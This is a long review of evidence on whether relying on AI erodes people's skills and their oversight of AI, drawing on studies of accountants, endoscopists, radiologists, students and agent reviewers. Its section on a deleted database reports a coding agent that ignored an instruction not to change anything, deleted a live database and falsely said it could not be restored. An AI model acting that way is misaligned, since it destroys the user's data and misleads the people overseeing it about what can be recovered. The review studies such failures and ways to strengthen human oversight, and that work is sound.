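In the news report *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That was true of only one of the two accountants who had used both systems. The other had never learned the tasks because she started this kind of work after the program arrived, which makes her more like a new programmer who has always had an agent.

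Both recovered. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic, and wrote manuals with their colleagues. The firm sent them on courses and paid the old program's vendor to help with the hardest cases.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but their conclusions about skill rest on the memories of three, the two accountants and their manager. They didn't test anyone. The case also gives some support to delegation. For ten years the program spared people work they disliked, and the tax office had no complaints about its reports. The trouble began when the firm took the program away. The accountants were unhappy about losing it, and even their manager, who was glad they had regained some know-how, thought automation was "the way to go" because profit margins were so thin.

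The risk existed before the firm changed systems. If an update had stopped the program from allocating the differences, the accountants would probably not have noticed, because they didn't know it was supposed to. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same research team, argues that more advanced automation often makes work cheaper and more efficient but also worsens this erosion of skill.

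### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated whether doctors who use it get worse at finding adenomas without it. They studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and who worked at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared roughly the three months before the introduction with the three months after.

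| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is hard to explain by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods, and other things besides the AI changed between them.

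On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer. This freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and for more than a third of patients they didn't know the reason for the examination.

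The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

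The doctors also did worse than expected with the AI on. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so these doctors should have reached about 36% with its help. They reached 25.3%, slightly less than they had managed alone a few months before. Perhaps they had become less careful even when the AI was on. A change in the patients would explain both low figures just as well. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors who used it on some days did worse than usual on the others.

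If AI did cause the decline, the doctors had probably not lost their skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose skill built up over that long. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so they may mainly have missed the less dangerous ones.

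In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
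| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

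The Norwegian results are reassuring, but they don't rule out some loss. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase.

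Doctors who learn with AI from the start may be more at risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), an analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped trainees and less experienced doctors detect more adenomas. It describes their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

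### Breast cancer screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that provides some of the best evidence for using AI to find cancer. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI's risk estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

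In a breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). They raised no more false alarms. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, detection rose from 60% to 71.1%. Cancers found between screenings occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). The trial showed that AI was no worse on this measure, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

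The researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI afterwards, so the trial can't show whether they lost any skill. If their unaided detection fell by a fifth, about as much as in the Polish study, they would find about 59% of cancers whenever the AI was unavailable. Even then, the AI would have to be unavailable about 30% of the time before the women were worse off overall than if the radiologists had never used it, so outages are a weak argument against a tool that helps this much.

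A stronger concern is that the 80.5% may not last. Radiologists still made the final judgement in the trial, and most of them had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. If their successors learn less and accept what the AI marks, they may miss cancers that today's radiologists would have caught. Detection with AI could then decline even if the AI stayed the same. Hospitals could check for this by testing new radiologists with and without the AI.

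### Papers that their authors may not understand

In research too, a correct result doesn't show that its author understands it. In August 2026, the computer scientist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for the field's major conferences was becoming more common.

The program committee of STOC, one of those conferences, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee still allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but it now limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public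 list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty wants university hiring committees to consider any of a candidate's earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

These rules show what worries experts in one field, but they don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers. Submissions could also have risen because people who understand their work are finishing it faster. A video is a fairly easy test, since an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote, while interview questions are harder to prepare for.

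It can be reasonable not to mind that an author can't follow their own proof. If software has checked it, the theorem is true and other people can use it. The author's understanding matters more for later work, such as choosing problems or teaching students, and a university that hires someone for thirty years is paying mostly for that understanding.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin restored the data despite a message from the agent that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced the company would keep live databases separate from those used in development.

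Lemkin was paying attention and had given a clear instruction, so neither lost skill nor approval fatigue explains what happened. The agent had enough access to delete the database, and his instruction was the only safeguard. The damage would have been permanent if he had believed the agent's account of it. One well-publicised accident is not evidence of how often agents do this, but it shows why the person in charge needs a way to check what an agent reports.

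### What workers and students report

In a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers that Lenharo describes, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure concern, and people can overestimate or underestimate how much skill they are losing.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 specific examples of AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. Respondents also said that less of their effort went into producing material and more into checking and adapting what the AI produced.

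This fits the experiments in which people accepted wrong answers from a chatbot they trusted. But trust may not be the cause, since people might trust AI most on tasks that need little thought. Someone who accepts an answer without thinking may also not remember doing so.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how reliance on AI can grow. They followed 43 software students at the University of Victoria in Canada who spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams. The course encouraged them to use AI, partly so they could spend less time on routine code and more on design.

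Some students handed over the design as well. They were working with unfamiliar technology under deadlines, so they let the AI make decisions they couldn't evaluate. They ended up with code they had created but didn't understand, and could only change it by asking the AI again. They described feeling ashamed and frustrated. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter", and some stopped caring about the project.

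Other students kept their judgement or regained it during the course. They already knew the technology or took the time to learn it, and they had the AI work in small steps they could test. Several said looser deadlines and a lesson on working with AI had helped.

The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't tell how the students would have felt about a difficult project without AI. Their group discussions also excluded some teams that had quarrelled or had members who didn't contribute. The spiral they describe is still believable, because a student who doesn't understand the code has little choice but to ask the AI to repair it, and then understands it even less.

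Cassee and colleagues also found that their rating scales had missed the problem, which they learned about only when students described their experience in their own words. Large surveys rely mostly on fixed questions, so they may miss similar problems.

Anthropic launched one of the largest surveys in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. Of these users, 86% said AI made them faster, 68% said they learned more with it, and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more were more likely to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely as everyone else to say they learned more.

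Anthropic didn't find that the heaviest delegators noticed they had stopped learning, but it acknowledges that its data don't rule out a loss of skill. The sample was also far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% were women. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, and anyone who had given up on Claude because it wasn't helping was unlikely to be in the survey.

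### Why people can feel that they are learning while losing skill

A person can learn more and still lose a skill, because what they learn may not be the skill they have stopped practicing. Suppose a programmer used to repair ten faults a week herself and learned something new from five of them. Now an agent repairs fifty a week, and she learns something new from ten by reading its explanations. She is right to say she learns more, but she no longer finds any faults herself, so her ability to find them may be fading.

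She is also unlikely to notice, because people usually discover they have lost a skill when they try to use it, and she has no reason to try while the agent is available. The Finnish accountants felt competent as long as they had their software. In the maths trial in Turkey, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had.

The word "more" is also a problem, because a respondent has to decide what to compare her learning with. She may remember how little she learned last year, before she used AI, but she can't observe how much she would have learned this year without it.

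The respondents may also be right. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who could use AI knew more about their topic a week later than those who couldn't. A worker who delegates formatting and spends the saved time reading could learn more. Anthropic could find out which explanation is correct by giving some of its respondents a short test without Claude and repeating it a year later.

### What people want from AI

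Anthropic asked people what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half described some form of augmentation, such as working with AI on things that felt meaningful or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time. About a third hoped everyone would share in the gains.

The respondents seem to expect AI to change other people's jobs more than their own. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job in the next year, while more than a third put the chance above 60% for a junior colleague. People in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years of experience did. Experienced workers often said that AI lacked the judgement their work required. Many of them probably acquired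 that judgement by doing the tasks that AI now does for beginners.

Wanting meaningful work is compatible with wanting to be rid of drudgery if the drudgery teaches people nothing. It is hard to know in advance which tasks teach nothing. The Finnish accountants were happy to leave depreciation calculations to software, but their manager thought that going back to doing them had made people better at noticing when a number didn't make sense.

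## Tests of ways to keep people capable and in charge

The Finnish manager's remark suggests that firms should have people keep doing some of the work that software could do. That is expensive, so a firm may prefer to start with something cheaper, such as describing the AI as a partner instead of a replacement, or changing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Researchers have tested both, but rarely for long enough to see whether people stay capable.

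### Describing the same AI differently

The most direct way to test whether describing AI as augmentation affects people's skills would be to give everyone the same AI, tell half that it will extend their abilities and half that it will do the job for them, and test both groups without it months later. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest experiments changed the label on a piece of work or the training people received, and they didn't test anyone's skill afterwards.

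*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) reports an experiment in which human-resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. The documents were the same in every case, but each manager read one of three accounts of who had produced them: the manager, using an AI tool; ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to the manager; or Alex, a human employee. Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference to how well they found errors, how often they asked for another review or whom they held responsible.

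Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did seem to affect managers whose own firms already listed AI agents on an organisational chart. In an initial survey, 23% of managers said their firms did this. For these managers, the employee label lowered accuracy by about 7 points, from 44 out of 100. The score combined the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. The label also moved about 9 percentage points of the responsibility away from the manager, most of it to the AI, and made managers 22 percentage points more likely to request another review.

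Asking for another review may be sensible for a manager who has missed many errors, and the experiment paid managers to ask for one when they had caught fewer than half. In a real firm, though, somebody else would have to do that review. The group was also small. If 23% of those who finished the experiment belonged to it, it had about 190 people, split between three labels. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass presents the results as a good reason not to treat agents as employees. The results don't show that calling AI a tool improves oversight in general, but the advice is very easy to follow, so a firm might reasonably accept it on weak evidence.

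In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used training to try to change how 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap thought about AI. The employees all had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half learned how to operate it, while the other half learned to treat it as a "thought partner", something like a smart intern, and practised going back and forth with it. Everyone then used Copilot to write a response to concerns about AI at the company.

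The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test had little room to show an improvement, because 68% of the documents got full marks. A larger share of the thought-partner group's documents got full marks (77%, compared with 62%), but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the scores. Also, 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the other group. The training didn't significantly strengthen people's belief that AI is a thought partner, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if they came to believe it.

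People may be less willing to add to creative work when they think AI has already done it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands saw three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI software had. Participants could then suggest a slogan of their own, and 26% did overall. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, even though people who saw it rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive.

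These participants didn't use any AI, and the experiment compared AI with a person instead of comparing two descriptions of AI. Still, it suggests that employers may not motivate a programmer by telling her she is in charge if she thinks the agent has already done the interesting part.

People may also pay little attention to descriptions of an AI system. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) described a fake AI system positively to some people and negatively to others before they did a task telling letters apart. The two groups' average trust scores were 47.4 and 48.0.

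### Making people think before they accept an answer

An interface can include what designers call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people do some thinking whatever they believe about the AI. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

Mitchell and colleagues call it pre-commitment when the programmer writes down her own rule for discounted orders before she sees the agent's plan. This stops the agent's answer from influencing her first judgement and leaves a record that she can compare with the plan. The agent could also hold back its plan until she asks for it, so that she can try the problem alone first. Or, when she is about to approve something, it could ask her, for example, what the approval assumes or what evidence would change her mind.

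In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing functions with ordinary explanations of an AI's advice. According to a summary by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Explanations can even increase overreliance, because people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

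*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion both helped. Two common kinds of explanation had no effect: those based on similar examples and those based on the features of a case that most influenced the AI's advice. Showing people how uncertain the AI was also had no effect, which is discouraging for proposals, like that of Gutoreva and colleagues, that AI systems should display their uncertainty.

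Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not hold for an experienced programmer reviewing code. Twenty also had people decide before they saw the AI's advice, to learn what they would have answered alone. Deciding first is itself a form of pre-commitment. Most commercial products show the AI's answer first, so people probably accept bad advice more often with those products than they did in these studies.

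### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on the kind of plan an agent writes before starting work. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft. One left out a necessary step, one included a wrong step, and one included irrelevant steps.

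Participants first rated how ready the work was for use. One group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A third had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both tasks. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

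People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore evidence that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but not that either works better than no question.

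Another analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted results. It suggests that the question about assumptions did harm, with the odds of judging the work correctly 55% lower than with no question. It also ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order, and it shows people doing better on faulty plans than on sound ones, instead of worse. The model may have been predicting wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case the question about assumptions would be significantly better than none. That is only a guess, and the experiment is weak evidence either way until the researchers explain the contradiction.

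The participants didn't mind the questions much. They rated the combination of both questions most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who had tried both questions and the plain button. Six preferred the question about assumptions, four the what-if question and one the button. One interviewee complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

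These people were paid by the hour to review plans, so the questions weren't keeping them from anything else. Users with work to finish may be less patient. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people preferred automated help because it took less effort, even though it was worse for their thinking. If a question takes the programmer half a minute and appears with each of 50 requests in an afternoon, she will spend 25 minutes on them and probably start answering by reflex. Asking her once, about the plan, would take half a minute, and designers could save further questions for actions that she can't undo.

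### Leaving part of the work to the person

An AI can also leave some of the work to the user, as the maths tutor in Turkey did by giving hints and withholding answers. The trial of that tutor is the best evidence for this approach, because the students didn't choose which tool they used.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that in many other experiments, people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The resulting groups can also be very small. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and classified 61% of the AI users as only working with the AI, 9% as only having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Roughly 70 students used AI, so the 9% amounts to six or seven people. Their gains may well have faded because they delegated, but that is too few students to show it.

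Randomly assigning people to different ways of using AI would give stronger evidence. A company could require half its trainees to ask the AI questions about the code it writes, as Shen and Tamkin's best-scoring programmers did, and then test all the trainees without AI a few months later.

### The cost of keeping people involved

Keeping a person involved can make the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited by Farach and colleagues, found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better, however, at creating content.

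For example, suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a person working alone would get 70. She reviews the AI's decisions and corrects five of its ten mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules eight of its 90 correct decisions, so together they get 87 right. She does much better with the AI than alone, but her employer would get more correct decisions by using the AI without her.

A person who checks an AI's decisions has a harder task when the AI is more accurate. If the AI gets 98 of 100 decisions right and she corrects half of its mistakes, she fixes one decision. Wrongly overruling one of the 98 correct decisions would cancel that gain. People may do better when they create content with AI because there is usually no single right answer to overrule, and they can pick the best parts of several drafts.

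The average counts all mistakes equally, so it can't determine whether the firm should keep the person. If one of the five mistakes she corrects would have deleted the customer database, the firm should accept eight needless corrections to minor decisions. Staying involved may also keep her able to take over later, which a score for today's decisions doesn't measure.

Farach and colleagues' experiment shows that forcing people to work together in a set way can turn out badly. Before the training, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Some pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

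| | Free to choose | Compulsory procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs assigned | 97 | 97 |
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 | 71 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |

About a third of the gap in scores arose because the AI that graded the documents favoured long ones. The pairs who followed the procedure also worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, but tiredness is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The procedure required pairs to meet, and at least 23 of the 97 couldn't. It also had Copilot write the first draft, although Copilot knew less about the company than the employees did. Having people write first might have worked better. Farach and colleagues also cite a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best, so collaboration with AI can work well.

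### Practice without AI

An interface affects people while they are using the AI, but employers can also protect workers' skill and attention at other times. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to do this, but their paper is an argument and tests none of them.

One way to keep people capable is to have them regularly work without AI. The trials that took AI away have tested this in a sense, because their comparison groups worked without it. But the Turkish students and the programmers learning Trio, who benefited from working unaided, were still learning a skill. An expert might need much less practice to keep a skill, and researchers haven't established how often a programmer would have to repair code by hand to stay good at finding faults.

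Working without an agent for part of the week reduces output by a limited amount. Suppose a programmer completes one repair an hour alone and two with an agent. If she works alone for 4 hours of a 40-hour week, she completes 76 repairs instead of 80, a loss of 5%. With an agent that lets her complete ten an hour, she completes 364 instead of 400, a loss of 9%. However fast the agent becomes, the loss never exceeds 10%, the share of her week she spends without it. The time she would need to review the agent's work has no such limit, because the amount she has to read grows with the agent's output.

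A firm could choose the tasks that give trainees the most useful practice. These could be slightly beyond their current ability, with the agent supplying a template at first and less help as they improve. This resembles the Turkish tutor, but a term of school maths differs greatly from years of training at work.

Rotating people between doing the same task with and without AI could relieve tiredness as well as maintain skill. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Shorter spells of approving requests might therefore help, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention.

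### Planted errors

An employer can also slip known errors into an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This helps because even careful reviewers can't tell on their own what they have missed.

An out-of-practice reviewer might find only two errors in 1,000 of an agent's actions and conclude that the agent is very accurate. Her employer can check this by planting 20 more errors. If she catches two of those, this suggests that she catches about 10% of errors, so the agent probably made about 20 errors of its own and she missed about 18 of them.

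That estimate is rough, because someone who catches two of 20 planted errors might really be catching anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The firm would need to plant many more to know how serious the problem is. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the firm has to remove any missed ones before they reach customers.

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts used the same method. It showed that planted errors can be a good way to reveal poor oversight, but not whether they also make reviewers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted errors and overlook the rest.

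They also suggest that the person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from its approval, and that employers shouldn't set targets that reward people for approving quickly. A programmer who needs the refund repair finished by Friday is a poor choice of reviewer because they would benefit from approving it quickly. A colleague with no deadline would have less reason to rush, but would take longer to understand the code.

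### Laws and training goals

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do what they require at every decision. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested that awareness alone may not achieve much. A company would learn more about whether its overseers are alert by planting errors for them to catch than by having them complete a course on automation bias.

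AI developers could also train models to leave people more capable. The Turkish tutor comes closest to testing this, but its designers changed only its instructions. Training on customer ratings could work against this aim if people dislike being made to think.

### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they catch errors or keep people capable.

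| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that gives hints instead of answers | Trial with nearly 1,000 students | Prevented a loss but produced no gain over books | Learners who want quick answers, and whoever prepares the material |
| Automated checks in place of routine approvals | Experiment with 1,053 testers | Don't keep people skilled or judge whether a plan is wise | The vendor, and users if the check fails |
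| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and other forcing functions | Several laboratory studies | Mostly novices, and mixed results for agents' plans | Users, in time and irritation |
| Regular work without AI | Comparison groups in trials of learners | Little evidence on how much practice experts need | Employers, in lost output |
| Planted errors | Reveal what reviewers miss | May not make reviewers more careful | Employers, and the workers they monitor |
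| Rotation, breaks and independent reviewers | Mostly arguments about fatigue and incentives | Little direct testing with agents | Employers |
| Describing AI as a tool or partner | No clear overall effect on the quality of work | Nobody tested later skill | Almost nobody |

The people who would pay for these measures often would not benefit from them. For example, an employer pays for a programmer's hours of practice, but if the programmer leaves, another firm gets someone who can still find faults in code.

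Harvard Business Review's *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win* (2026) predicts that automation will bring earlier gains but that augmentation will probably do better in the long run. If that is right, some firms will find it worth paying for practice and careful review themselves. But this is a forecast, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has little reason to wait for long-run gains.
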